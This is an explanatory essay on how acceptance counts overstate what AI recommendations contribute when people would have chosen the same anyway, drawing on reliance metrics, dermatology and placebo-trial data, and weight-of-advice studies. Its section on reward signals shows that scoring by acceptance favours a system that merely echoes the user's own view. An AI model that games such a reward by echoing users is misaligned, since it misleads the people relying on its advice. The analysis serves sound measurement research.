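# Crediting AI recommendations for choices people would have made anyway

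## What does it mean to credit a recommendation for a choice already made?

Many AI systems recommend a choice and leave the decision to a person. A diagnostic tool marks a shadow on a scan as a likely tumour, and a radiologist decides what goes in the report. A streaming service puts a film at the top of the page, and the subscriber decides whether to watch it. Researchers call this field human-AI decision-making, and they take much of their method from older psychology research on the judge-advisor system, in which one person hears advice and then decides alone.

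People who build or pay for a recommendation system want to know whether its recommendations help. They can't tell from how often people follow the recommendations, even if they also measure how well those choices turn out, because some people would have made the same choices anyway. For example, when a streaming service puts a film at the top of its page, some of the subscribers who watch it had already decided to. The recommendation didn't change what they watched, but each of them still adds one to the count of successful recommendations.

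### A buyer with 1,000 products

Suppose a buyer for a chain of shops forecasts every quarter whether demand for each of 1,000 products will rise or fall. An AI system makes its own forecasts from past sales, without access to hers. For each product, she looks at the system's forecast and then enters her final one. A quarter later, the sales figures show whether demand for each product rose or fell.

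The buyer's forecast does not affect demand, and the sales figures arrive whatever she chose, so once the quarter is over anyone can work out how she would have done with either answer. Most real decisions don't allow this comparison. An employer who hires one of two candidates on an AI system's recommendation never learns how the other would have turned out. For the buyer, the only unknown is what she would have forecast without seeing the system's answer.

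That hidden forecast is her *prior inclination*: what she would choose without seeing the recommendation. The *recommendation* is the system's forecast for the product. *Acceptance* means that her final forecast equals the recommendation, whether or not she changed her mind. *Switching* is the narrower case in which she started with a different forecast and moved to the recommended one. An *override* is a case where she saw the recommendation and entered the other answer. A log of recommendations and final forecasts is enough to count acceptances and overrides, but counting switches also requires knowing her prior inclination.

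*Credit* is the share of a result that a chosen scoring rule assigns to the recommendation. For instance, a vendor's contract might give the system a point whenever the buyer accepts a forecast and demand then moves as predicted. *Contribution* is the difference between the result with the recommendation and the result without it, which does not depend on the contract. Suppose the buyer was already going to forecast a rise in demand for umbrellas, the system also forecast a rise, and demand rose. The system gets a point under the vendor's rule, but its contribution is zero because she would have been right without it.

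### The four cases

Suppose the system forecasts a rise for some product. The buyer may or may not have already leaned that way, and her final forecast may or may not be a rise.

| Her prior inclination | Her final forecast | What happened | Effect on her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise | Rise | Acceptance without switching | None |
| Fall | Rise | Acceptance by switching | Moved to the recommendation |
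| Fall | Fall | Override, keeping her own view | None |
| Rise | Fall | Override, dropping her own view as well | Moved away from the recommendation |

The bottom row is odd but possible. A buyer who thoroughly distrusts the system might take its agreement as a bad sign and reverse her choice. The recommendation did change her choice, but away from what it recommended, so a rule that credits acceptance gives it nothing. Apart from that case, a recommendation changes the choice only when the buyer switches to what it recommends. However, both rows that end in "rise" count as acceptance, and a log of final forecasts doesn't distinguish between them.

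A switch is not always an improvement. If she leaned towards "fall", switched to "rise" and demand fell, the recommendation made a negative contribution.

A forecast that confirms the buyer's answer can still be useful. Once she sees that the system agrees with her, she may order forty cases instead of twenty, or she may stop worrying and go home on time. The recommendation has then changed the size of her order or the length of her day, and the same comparison applies to each. For the order, we would ask how many cases she would have bought without the recommendation. The example is limited to rise or fall so that there is only one choice to keep track of.

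Researchers who measure reliance on AI have increasingly dealt with the agreed cases by leaving them out. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define a decision-maker's reliance level as a conditional probability,

$$\gamma = \Pr[a = y^{AI} \mid y^{AI} \neq y^{H}]$$

where $y^{H}$ is the person's own prediction, $y^{AI}$ is the recommendation and $a$ is the final choice. For the buyer, this means collecting the products on which her prior inclination and the system's forecast differ, and finding the fraction on which she ended with the system's forecast. Products on which they agreed drop out altogether, since on this definition no reliance level exists there. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a paper on how skewed data affects people's use of AI advice, takes the same line: when the first human decision and the advice coincide,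 nobody can infer reliance.

Guo and colleagues ask whether a person followed the AI or her own judgment. When both gave the same answer, her final choice can't show which she followed, so they treat the answer as undefined rather than zero. Contribution depends on whether the outcome would have differed without the recommendation. If she was already inclined toward the recommended choice and kept to it, the outcome would have been the same whichever she followed, so the contribution is zero.

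Some measures don't separate choices that advice changed from choices people would have made anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on people deciding with AI advice. Eight report an "agreement fraction", the share of decisions that match the advice, which is the same as acceptance. Eight report a "switch fraction", the share of decisions that people changed after seeing the advice. Studies often report the two together, but the agreement fraction includes every case where the person already held the view the AI recommended.

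The same trouble turns up in how experiments label right and wrong answers. If the first decision, the advice and the final decision can each be correct or incorrect, there are eight combinations, and Raees and Papangelis set out how three schools of measurement name them. Take the buyer who leaned the wrong way, received the same wrong forecast from the system and stayed where she was. The "traditional" school, which ten of the 22 studies follow, calls this over-reliance on AI. If she and the system were both right and she stayed put, it is "appropriate reliance". So the system takes the blame for errors she would have made without it, as well as the credit for her successes. The newer "appropriateness" school, also with ten studies, marks both combinations as not applicable. (The remaining two studies follow a scheme that calls them detrimental and beneficial reliance.)

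Leaving out the cases where people already agreed with the AI requires knowing something about what they thought beforehand. In 20 of the 22 experiments, participants made a first decision before they saw any advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a study of how best to combine human and AI judgements, also handles data without a first decision by using a control group that worked without AI. For each case, the acceptance rate is the drop in disagreement with the AI from the control group to the advised group, as a share of the control group's disagreement. If the whole control group agreed with the AI, the rate is zero. A company that has only a log of recommendations and final choices has neither first decisions nor a control group.

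### Coincidence and selective adherence

High acceptance of advice that matches what people already think can have two different causes that are easy to confuse.

The buyer's forecast may match the system's by coincidence. Both cover the same products and may well draw on much the same sales history, so they will often be the same. Every match counts as acceptance, even if the buyer does not trust the system or has not read its forecast.

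In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 adults to tell apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and to pick which of two photographs showed the larger crowd. Participants saw a machine-learning model's recommendation on some questions but not on others. Without seeing it, they gave the same answer as the model 50.7% of the time on animals and 50.4% on crowds. When they saw it, the figures were 84.4% and 77.5%. Counting acceptances would credit the model with the full 84.4%, although participants gave the same answer about half the time without seeing its recommendation.

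The design explains much of the near-even split. Suresh and colleagues picked the questions so that the recommendation was wrong in half of them. Unaided participants were about equally accurate on both halves, so they matched the right recommendations about as often as they avoided the wrong ones, and their average rate of agreement had to be near 50%. Advisers in ordinary use are presumably right more than half the time. When a person and a system are both usually right, they usually agree, so the overlap outside this experiment should tend to be larger.

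Their study also shows that the rest of the acceptance did not always help participants. When the recommendation was wrong, participants' accuracy was about 36 percentage points lower on both tasks than with no recommendation, so the model had a large, harmful effect on their choices for those questions.

*Selective adherence* is people's tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits their existing beliefs. Suppose the buyer is convinced that the fashion for home baking is over, but leans towards forecasting a rise for cake tins because a promotion is coming. The system forecasts a fall, and she readily switches because this fits her belief about baking. She also leans towards a rise for garden chairs, and the system again forecasts a fall, but she overrides it because it conflicts with her general optimism about the summer. She initially disagreed with the system on both products,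 so her agreement on cake tins was not a coincidence, but she was more willing to change her mind when the forecast fit her beliefs.

Selective adherence and agreement that would have happened anyway are easy to confuse because they look the same in a summary table. Suppose someone sorts the buyer's 1,000 decisions by whether the recommendation fitted her views and finds that she accepted nearly everything that fitted and much less of what didn't. A buyer with no bias would produce the same table, because she would accept any recommendation that matched what she was about to enter. To test for selective adherence, one has to set those products aside and check whether, among the rest, she switched more often when the recommendation suited her wider beliefs.

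Two sources suggest that she might. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) identifies a preference for information that confirms prior beliefs as one of the common mental shortcuts behind automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated outputs and discount contrary information. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a paper on how people choose among AI advisers, cites earlier work indicating that agreeing with an AI's conclusion can make people scrutinise its reasoning less.

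The distinction also matters for measuring what a recommendation contributed. Coincidence changes no choices, so crediting the recommendation is a mistake, and one that would arise even if every user were perfectly level-headed. Selective adherence does change choices. The buyer's switch on cake tins was a real contribution, good or bad depending on demand, and a scoring rule could rightly count it. The problem is that she switches mostly in the direction she already favored.

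### Where the score becomes a training target

This kind of scorekeeping matters more when the score is used to train the system. Developers improve many AI models by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, some procedure scores it, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. The score is called the *reward signal*. A program can often check a sum or a piece of code immediately. No program can check a demand forecast on the day the system makes it, and it may never be clear whether advice about taking a job was good. In such cases, developers rely on what users do or say, or wait for later results if there are any.

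*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) lays out the difficulty for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The developer would like to know whether the user truly preferred the answer, and cannot observe it. What the developer gets instead is a proxy such as copying, liking or sharing, from which to train a *reward model*, a second model that predicts the number. The paper treats a copy as the joint outcome of two things: the user liked the answer, and she bothered to act on it. A missing copy is therefore ambiguous, since she may have disliked the answer or may simply have read it and moved on. *RLHF Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Alignment with Implicit User Feedback* (2025) proposes something similar for systems that recommend things in conversation, with a reward model that estimates the user's satisfaction from signals that include her engagement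 and the change in her mood over the exchange. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

Neither kind of signal records what the user would have done without the recommendation. She may copy a sentence she was about to write anyway, and the record looks the same as if she had copied one she would never have thought of. Waiting for the results helps because it shows whether the recommendation was right, but it doesn't solve this problem. If the buyer's system is rewarded whenever she accepts a forecast that comes true, it is also rewarded for umbrellas, where she already knew the answer.

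## How can advice that changes nothing look successful?

A buyer and a system that are both usually right will usually agree, whether the product is an umbrella or something else. Adding numbers to the umbrella example shows how good a system can look because of that agreement alone.

### Counting the forecasts

Suppose the buyer, working alone, is right about 700 of her 1,000 products, and the system is right about 800. If their errors are independent, the system is right about 80% of the products she gets right, which is 560 of 700, and 80% of those she gets wrong, which is 240 of 300.

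| | System right | System wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer right | 560 | 140 | 700 |
| Buyer wrong | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Each forecast is either a rise or a fall, so the two answers match when both are right or both are wrong. They match on 620 products and differ on 380.

Now suppose she glances at the system's recommendations but never changes a forecast. She ends the quarter with 700 right, as she would have without the system, so its contribution is zero. But in the log, her final forecast matched the recommendation on 620 products, and 560 of those forecasts were right, a success rate of 90.3%. She overrode the system on the other 380 and was right on 140 of them, or 36.8%.

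The system had no effect on anything, but a manager who saw the gap between those two percentages would probably conclude that it works and that the buyer should stop overriding it. When two forecasters who are usually right give the same answer, that answer is very likely to be right, so the matching products are mostly ones the buyer was going to get right anyway. Sorting by match therefore credits the system with her good forecasts.

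The manager's advice would be good here, because the system was right on 240 of the 380 disagreements and she would have scored 800 by always following it. But the log would appear to support the same advice with a worse system. Suppose the system is right on only 600 products and everything else stays the same. The two now agree on 540 products, and she is right on 420 of those (77.8%). She overrides it on 460 and is right on 280 (60.9%). Following still seems to beat overriding by about 17 points, yet she is correct to override, since the system would have been right on only 180 of the 460. If she always followed it, her score would drop from 700 to 600. For a buyer who ignores the system completely, a gap in this direction appears with any system that is right more than half the time.

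### A buyer who switches half the time

Suppose instead that she switches to the system's answer in half of the disagreements, without being able to tell which ones it has right. She switches on 190 products, moving to the right answer on 120 and to the wrong one on 70. On the 190 where she keeps her own answer, she is right on 70. Adding the 560 that both had right, she ends with 560 + 120 + 70 = 750 correct forecasts, 50 more than she would have made without the system.

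In the log, the success rate of accepted advice fell from 90.3% when she ignored the system to 84.0% (680 of 810 recommendations) when it started helping her. Her switches come from disagreements, where the system is right only 63% of the time, so adding them to the easy successes lowers the overall rate.

These counts also reproduce a contradiction that Guo and colleagues found in the research on reliance. The buyer's 250 remaining errors are usually labelled as 120 cases of under-reliance, where she kept her own wrong answer against a right recommendation, and 130 cases of over-reliance, where she ended on a wrong recommendation. She would do better by switching more often, since always switching would give her 800 correct choices, yet the labels make over-reliance look like the bigger problem and make greater scepticism seem the obvious remedy. Sixty of the 130 are products that both she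 and the AI got wrong from the start, so changing how readily she switches would not fix them. Raees and Papangelis add that studies still confuse how much people rely on AI with whether they do so appropriately.

Guo and colleagues propose measuring the loss in results instead, against an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. If the two forecasts were the only information available, that person would always side with the system and get 800 right. The buyer's loss is then 50 correct forecasts, all from switching too rarely.

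### An echo against an informative adviser

An *echo* is a recommendation that repeats what the person was already inclined to choose because it was derived from that inclination. For instance, the chain might install a system that reads the buyer's draft order and recommends the forecast the draft implies. She accepts all 1,000 recommendations, and 700 of them are right. The table compares this system with the informative one, both when the buyer ignores the informative system's recommendations and when she switches in half of the disagreements.

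| Scoring rule | Informative system, ignored | Informative system, half of disagreements switched | Echo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 620 | 810 | 1,000 |
| Accepted and right | 560 | 680 | 700 |
| Success rate of accepted advice | 90.3% | 84.0% | 70.0% |
| All final forecasts that were right | 700 | 750 | 700 |
| Contribution | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Ranking the systems by how many recommendations the user accepts puts the one that only repeats her own choices first. Ranking them by the success rate of accepted advice puts that system last, but it also ranks another system higher when she ignored it than when she used it.

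An acceptance count is a poor guide to results even when there is no echo. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and that people follow two-thirds of the time. Their final accuracy could be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on whether they override its correct recommendations or its wrong ones. The buyer's 810 acceptances could produce any final score from 610 to 890, even if she only overrides the system on products where they disagreed.

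"Accepted and right" sounds much more sensible. It is the rule in the vendor's contract, but it still prefers the echo here, 700 to 680. To find when this happens in general, let $p$ be the share of cases the person gets right alone, $q$ the share the adviser gets right, and $a$ the share of disagreements in which the person switches. Their errors are independent, as before. The informative adviser earns a point whenever both were right from the start, and whenever the adviser alone was right and the person switched:

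$$pq + a(1-p)q$$

The echo earns a point whenever the person was right, which is $p$. The echo therefore wins if $p > pq + a(1-p)q$. Subtracting $pq$ from both sides and dividing by $(1-p)q$ gives

$$a < \frac{p(1-q)}{(1-p)q}$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $q = 0.8$, the right-hand side is 0.14/0.24, or about 58%. If the buyer switches in fewer than 58% of disagreements, the rule gives a higher score to a system that copies her than to one that is better than she is. Over 1,000 products, the echo earns 140 points on products where she is right and the informative system is wrong. The informative system could correct her on 240 products, and she must accept at least 140 of those corrections for it to make up the difference.

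The threshold also equals the person's odds of being right (7 to 3 for the buyer) divided by the adviser's odds (4 to 1). People need to switch much less often for a far better adviser, and for a system that is right 95% of the time, the threshold falls to 12%. If the two are nearly equal, it approaches 100%, and the echo wins almost regardless of what the person does. The rule therefore most disadvantages tools that offer skilled people a modest improvement. Many people switch less than half the time, since they tend to give their own first view more weight than an adviser's.

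The problem remains even if the buyer judges well when to switch. Suppose she never switches to a wrong answer, and switches to the right one on 132 of the 240 products where the system could correct her. The system has then raised her from 700 right answers to 832, but its accepted-and-right score is 560 + 132 = 692, below the echo's 700.

### Scoring the final result

The average final result does better. The person starts with a score of $p$. Switching in a share $a$ of disagreements gains $a(1-p)q$ from errors the adviser corrects and loses $ap(1-q)$ from right answers the person abandons. The difference simplifies, and the average final result is

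$$p + a(q-p)$$

The buyer's average final result is 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.75 with the informative system and $p$, or 0.7, with the echo. If she switches at all, an adviser better than she is ranks above the echo and a worse one ranks below it, with no threshold to meet. Subtracting her unaided score from both results would give the same ranking and put the echo at zero. The average final result and the accepted-and-right rule differ only in how they treat overrides. When she overrides the informative system and is right, the average final result includes that forecast and the accepted-and-right rule leaves it out. With an echo she has nothing to override, so the same forecast counts as an acceptance.

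Averages can also mislead when the two systems are used for different decisions. The chain might use the echo for staples such as milk and bread, where the buyer is right 90% of the time, and the informative system for new products, where she is right 60% of the time and its help brings her to 70%. The echo would then have a 90% success rate and the informative system 70%.

This can also happen without anyone assigning a system to the easy products. Suppose the buyer also decides which new lines to stock and is good at choosing them. A system trained on her past choices recommends the lines she was about to pick. The recommended lines outsell the others, and an analyst credits the system for the result of her judgment. The analyst never looked at acceptance, but the comparison still fails. The recommendations match her preferences so closely that dividing products by recommendation also divides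 them by her opinion of them. Giving each system a random share of the same products would fix the staples example, because both systems would then start from the same unaided score.

### What 1,508 skin diagnoses show

The invented numbers are quite close to some real ones. Wies, Hauser and Brinker (2024), in *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, tabulated 1,508 diagnoses by 109 clinicians who had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. The clinicians first diagnosed each lesion alone, then saw the same lesions again in later rounds, at least two weeks apart, with an AI system that gave a diagnosis and explained it.

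The clinicians were right 999 times (66%) on their own, and the AI was right 1,212 times (80%). With the AI's help, the clinicians were right 1,095 times (73%), so a before-and-after comparison credits it with 96 more correct diagnoses. Their final diagnosis matched the AI's in 1,189 cases, and 994 of those were right (83.6%). It differed in 319 cases, and 101 of those were right (31.7%). That 52-point gap in accuracy is almost the same as the buyer's 54-point gap when she ignored the system altogether.

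An echo that repeated each clinician's first diagnosis could have scored up to 999 under the accepted-and-right rule, five more than the AI that added the 96. That maximum assumes clinicians always stick with a diagnosis the system confirms. In 58 of the 853 cases where the clinician and the AI were both right at first, the clinician then changed to a wrong diagnosis, which Wies and colleagues think unrealistic explanations might have caused. At that rate the echo would score about 931, and the rule would favour the AI. I expect some of the 58 changes had nothing to do with the AI, since doctors who look at the same lesion weeks apart don't always reach the same answer. Either way, the gap between the two scores is small for a tool that improved the results this much.

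The same tables give the counts for the 15 best clinicians and the 20 worst. The best were right on 179 of 205 diagnoses alone but only 167 with the AI, while the worst improved from 127 to 173 out of 272. Yet the best were right on 86.4% of the diagnoses that matched the AI's and the worst on 77.8%, so the success rate of accepted advice would make the AI look more helpful to the group whose results fell. The drop and the gain are both probably exaggerated, because Wies and colleagues picked the groups by how well they had done, and people whose first score was unusually high or low tend to land nearer the average the next time. That doesn't affect the comparison of success rates, which are high for the best clinicians mainly because they are good at diagnosis.

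### Patients who took their placebo

Drug researchers faced this problem long before AI advice existed. They also have an unusually clear example of it, because they can give people a treatment that does nothing.

The Coronary Drug Project randomly assigned men who had survived a heart attack to a placebo or one of several drugs, including clofibrate, which lowers fats in the blood. *Two main ways to analyze clinical trial data*, a commentary by Curt Furberg in the James Lind Library, reports the results published in 1980. After five years, 18.2% of the clofibrate group and 19.4% of the placebo group had died, a difference that chance could easily explain. But among the men on clofibrate, 15.0% of those who took at least 80% of their pills had died, compared with 24.6% of those who took fewer. Someone who saw only the clofibrate group might conclude that the drug works if patients take it.

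The researchers then made the same comparison in the placebo group. Of the men who took their placebo faithfully, 15.1% had died, compared with 28.2% of the others. Similar shares of both groups took their pills faithfully. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* reports that about a third of the men in each group fell short of the 80% mark (33.5% on clofibrate, 32.7% on placebo).

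The same pattern appeared in the Aspirin Myocardial Infarction Study, where 5.1% of the patients who took their placebo regularly died, compared with 22.0% of those who didn't. The figures for aspirin were nearly identical. A later meta-analysis, which the James Lind Library commentary also describes, found that good adherence was associated with about half the odds of dying, whether the pill was a real drug (odds ratio 0.55) or a placebo (0.56). Adherence to harmful drugs was associated with higher mortality, so a treatment with a strong enough effect of its own can outweigh the pattern.

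The most likely explanation is that people who take their pills would have done better anyway, perhaps because they were healthier to begin with or look after themselves better in other ways. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* mentions a study in which people who reliably took their placebo had better outcomes even for car and workplace accidents. The buyer's case is similar, but the comparison is between products instead of people. The products on which she "followed" the system are the ones on which she was already likely to be right, so she would have done better on them anyway.

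The 1980 researchers tried to adjust for the differences using 40 characteristics measured at the start of the trial, but the gap hardly moved. For decades people cited this as proof that no adjustment could work. Murray and Hernán (2018) disagree in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*. They used newer statistical methods and accounted for how each man's health and habits changed during the trial. An earlier reanalysis of theirs had cut the placebo gap from 10.9 percentage points to 2.5. In 2018 their main estimate was 0.01 points, although the 95% confidence interval ran from about −12 to +13, so the data are compatible with a sizeable gap in either direction. I find it more persuasive that several different models all gave estimates between −0.7 and 4.5 points.

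The reanalysis needed 39 facts about each man at the start and new measurements every four months for five years. For the buyer, the equivalent would be whatever shaped her own forecast for each product, such as what she had noticed in the shops, what a supplier had told her and how sure she was. A log of recommendations and final choices has none of that. Murray and Hernán could also check their method against a treatment they had good reason to think neither helped nor harmed, whereas a company adjusting its own log doesn't know the true answer.

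The standard remedy in drug trials is to compare everyone assigned to the treatment with everyone assigned to the control, whether or not they took the treatment. Researchers call this *intention-to-treat* analysis, and Joseph Bell used it in a whooping cough vaccine trial he reported in 1941. The average final result applies the same idea to advice, because it includes the cases where people override it. But people who never take a drug can't benefit from it, so the comparison understates the drug's effect on those who do. Likewise, the buyer's gain, $a(q-p)$, depends on how often she switches as well as on how good the system is, so an excellent system that she ignores scores zero. That score is right for the system's contribution but doesn't measure its accuracy.

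### What agreement is worth

There is a good objection to all this. I have been treating the 620 products on which the buyer and the system agree as cases where the system did nothing, and in one sense that is wrong. Before she sees its forecast, she has a 70% chance of being right about any given product. Once she learns that an independent system agrees with her, the chance rises to

$$\frac{pq}{pq + (1-p)(1-q)} = \frac{0.56}{0.62} \approx 90\%$$

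That is useful to know, even though her forecast stays the same.

Suppose she can place a bolder order on any product, buying more than usual if she expects a rise and less if she expects a fall. A bolder order earns £100 more than her usual one when her forecast is right and loses £300 when it is wrong, so it pays only if she is more than 75% likely to be right. Working alone, she is right 70% of the time, so she should never place one. With the independent system, she can place bolder orders on the 620 products where its forecast matches hers. She gains £100 on 560 of them and loses £300 on 60, for a profit of £38,000. The system therefore makes a real contribution without changing any of her forecasts.

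With the echo, she sees agreement on all 1,000 products. If she takes it to mean what agreement meant before, she places 1,000 bolder orders, gaining £70,000 on the 700 she gets right and losing £90,000 on the 300 she gets wrong. She is still right only 70% of the time because the echo only repeats her own view, so the extra confidence it gives her costs her £20,000.

So I think the objection is right about independent agreement, but it doesn't justify scoring by acceptance, which gives more credit to the system that echoes her than to the one that earned her the £38,000. The value of agreement lies in its effect on the size of the order, which we can measure.

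Real advisers usually fall somewhere between making independent errors and repeating the person's own answers. Suppose the system is right on 800 products, but these include all 700 that the buyer gets right. It still forecasts better than she does, and it never saw her answers. But they now agree on 900 products, both wrong on 200 of them, and agreement raises her chance of being right only to 77.8%. The skin diagnoses show a milder version of this overlap. The clinicians were right 66% of the time alone and 85% of the time when the AI gave the same answer. With independent errors, the second figure would have been about 89%, and both would have been wrong on about 100 lesions instead of 150. Wies and colleagues describe the two sets of answers as independent because the clinicians gave their first diagnosis without advice. The clinicians and the AI did reach their answers separately, but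 their errors still overlapped, presumably because some lesions are hard for everybody.

Agreement loses more of its value if the adviser knows the first answer, as happens with second opinions in medicine. In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), 149 specialists diagnosed skin biopsies and then diagnosed the same biopsies again at least a year later. For a random subset of cases, the researchers showed them another specialist's real diagnosis, which was either more or less severe than the participant's own earlier one. For the other cases, the researchers told them that no earlier diagnosis was available. Participants who saw a more severe diagnosis were 1.52 times as likely to raise their own as those who saw none, and those who saw a milder one were 1.38 times as likely to lower theirs. Some of these changes were away from diagnoses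 they had got right the first time. Specialists who had said beforehand that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all showed much the same pattern.

Joann Elmore, who led the trial, concludes in UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?* that second readers should not see the first opinion if their own is meant to be independent. The same reasoning applies to an AI system that can read a person's draft before it answers.

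People don't seem to be good at discounting for this. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) had participants estimate the calories in various foods, then revise their estimates after seeing other people's. Some participants saw independently sampled opinions, and others saw interdependent ones, which tend to agree with each other. In a 2008 conference abstract, the researchers reported that participants were more accurate with the independent opinions but more confident with the interdependent ones. They attributed this to people noticing whether opinions are consistent but neglecting why. If that carries over to AI advice, the buyer will feel surer of her forecasts with the echo, which never contradicts her, than with the system that disagrees on 380 products and is right about most of them.

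### When both are wrong

Researchers call it *false confirmation* when AI advice repeats a person's error. The independent system falsely confirms the buyer on 60 of the 620 products where they agree, and the echo does so on 300 of 1,000. The accepted-and-right rule gives neither system points for these wrong forecasts, but it deducts none.

A false confirmation usually leaves the choice as it was. Wies and colleagues count 150 cases in which the clinician and the AI were both wrong at first, and in 131 of them the clinician kept the wrong diagnosis. Most of those errors would presumably have happened without the AI. But the AI's agreement can stop the clinician from looking further. Doctors call settling on a diagnosis too early *premature closure*, a common source of medical error.

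Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for signs of this among 28 pathology experts, most of whom had at least 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Laboratories use this figure to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test, so an overestimate can lead them to trust a false negative. Each expert assessed 20 images alone and, two weeks later, assessed them again with estimates from a real AI model, which was accurate on about half of them.

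Rosbach and colleagues then took final estimates that were off by more than five percentage points and compared two groups. In 78 cases, the AI's estimate had been within 15 points of the expert's first estimate, and both had erred in the same direction. In the other 139, the AI's estimate had been further from the expert's first one. The experts were more confident in their wrong answers when the AI had roughly repeated their mistake, averaging 3.87 on a scale from 1 to 5, than when it had not, averaging 3.24.

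That is what one would expect if agreement raises confidence whether or not the answer is right, but the comparison can't establish it, because when an image looks clear, the expert and the AI will tend to give similar estimates and the expert will feel confident with or without help. The experts rated their confidence in the first round, before they saw any advice, so one could check whether it rose more when the AI agreed. But Rosbach and colleagues report only the averages from the second round, without a significance test for the difference.

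## Do people follow advice more when it matches what they already think?

To test whether people follow advice more when it fits their views, researchers have to check whether advice that differs slightly from a person's first answer moves them more than advice that differs greatly. The buyer's rise-or-fall forecasts can't show this, because they either match the system's or they don't. Psychologists have mostly used numerical estimates, which can differ by a little or a lot.

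### How far people move

The usual measure is the *weight of advice*, the distance a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance she could have moved:

$$w = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

Suppose someone guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and then learns that another person guessed 1830. If she changes her answer to 1885, she has moved 20 of the 75 years between the two guesses, so the weight is 20/75, or about 0.27. A weight of 0 means that she kept her own answer, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted the adviser's. If the advice equals her first answer, the formula divides by zero and the weight is undefined. The measure therefore excludes cases where she already agreed with the adviser, as does Guo and colleagues' definition of reliance.

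Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students to each date 15 historical events. The students then saw each question again, with their own estimate and one the computer had drawn at random from an earlier group, and gave a final answer. They earned a small bonus for every final answer that was more accurate than average.

The average weight was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged less than 0.5. Few individual answers were close to the average, though. The weight was 0.3 or less in 58% of answers and 0.7 or more in 22%, so students often largely ignored the advice and sometimes largely adopted it.

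The students still gained from the advice. Their average error fell from 56.2 years to 44.8. The other students' estimates were about as good as their own, and Yaniv calculates that the best average weight for the advice would have been about 0.44. He argues that they gave it less because people can recall the reasons for their own opinion but not for someone else's, so their own seems better supported. The more knowledgeable half of the students, who presumably had more reasons to recall, gave the advice a weight of 0.20, against 0.33 for the rest.

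Yaniv also mentions a 1989 review of genetic counselling, which concluded that people's intentions about having children before counselling were the best predictor of their decisions afterwards. A counsellor who took credit for every decision that agreed with her advice would be taking credit for many decisions that people already intended to make.

### Near and distant advice

In two further experiments, Yaniv varied how far the advice was from the student's own estimate. For 48 students, the computer sorted 120 earlier estimates by their distance from the student's answer and picked one that was near, intermediate or far (24, 50 and 94 years away on average). For another 76 students, the computer made up the advice by moving each student's own estimate up or down by a fixed number of years. The table gives the average weights.

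| Experiment and group | Near | Intermediate | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real estimates, more knowledgeable students | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Real estimates, less knowledgeable students | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Made-up advice, more knowledgeable students | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Made-up advice, less knowledgeable students | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

In both experiments, more knowledgeable students gave advice less weight the further it was from their own view. Less knowledgeable students did so only when the computer made up the advice.

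People can give advice less weight and still move further toward it. Multiplying the weights in the top row by the average distances gives moves of roughly 8, 14 and 16 years. These students gave the far advice about half the weight they gave the near advice, but moved about twice as far.

The computer derived the made-up advice from each student's own answer, so the advice was close to an echo. Half of it pointed towards the true date and half away from it, so overall it contained no information about the dates. None of the students noticed the pattern, and they gave the advice about as much weight as students usually give to real estimates. Their accuracy hardly changed, but they had some sense of which advice was wrong. The more knowledgeable students gave far advice a weight of 0.27 when it pointed towards the truth and 0.18 when it pointed away. It can be sensible for a person to follow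 advice because it fits what she already knows, provided that what she knows is true.

Three distances are too few to show the shape of a curve. *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015) describes six experiments that tested many more distances, measured mostly as a percentage of the person's first estimate. In one, 27 students estimated the distances between 60 pairs of European capitals. A computer generated advice between 5% and 75% away from each estimate and presented it as coming from a participant who had ranked 7th out of 100. In other experiments, people estimated calories or historical dates, and some experiments used advice up to 150% away from the first estimate.

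Across all six experiments, the weight people gave advice rose steeply as it moved from very close to moderately different, peaked at a distance of about 64%, and then fell slowly. The fitted curve's coefficients imply a weight of about 0.15 for advice 5% away, 0.32 at the peak and 0.27 for advice 150% away. The rise was significant in every experiment, but the fall was significant in only three and not in the pooled data. The evidence that people discount distant advice, though that finding is better known, is therefore weaker than the evidence that they give little weight to very close advice.

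Very close advice gets a low weight because people mostly keep their original answer. In two of the experiments, participants ignored the closest advice about 80% of the time. With historical dates, the figure fell to about 40% once the advice was moderately far away. Schultze and colleagues suggest that people treat answers within a small range of their own estimate as practically the same. Close advice still made participants more confident in the answer they had kept. In the capitals experiment, that gain disappeared once the advice was 35 to 40% away.

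This matters for any system that scores acceptance of numbers, because hardly anyone enters exactly the recommended figure and the scorer has to allow some tolerance. Suppose the vendor counts an order as accepted if it is within 5% of the recommendation. A buyer who would have ordered 100 cases, sees a recommendation of 104 and still orders 100 counts as having accepted it. If she behaves like these students, then when the recommendation is this close to her own figure, most of her acceptances will be orders she didn't change.

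### When it makes sense to discount distant advice

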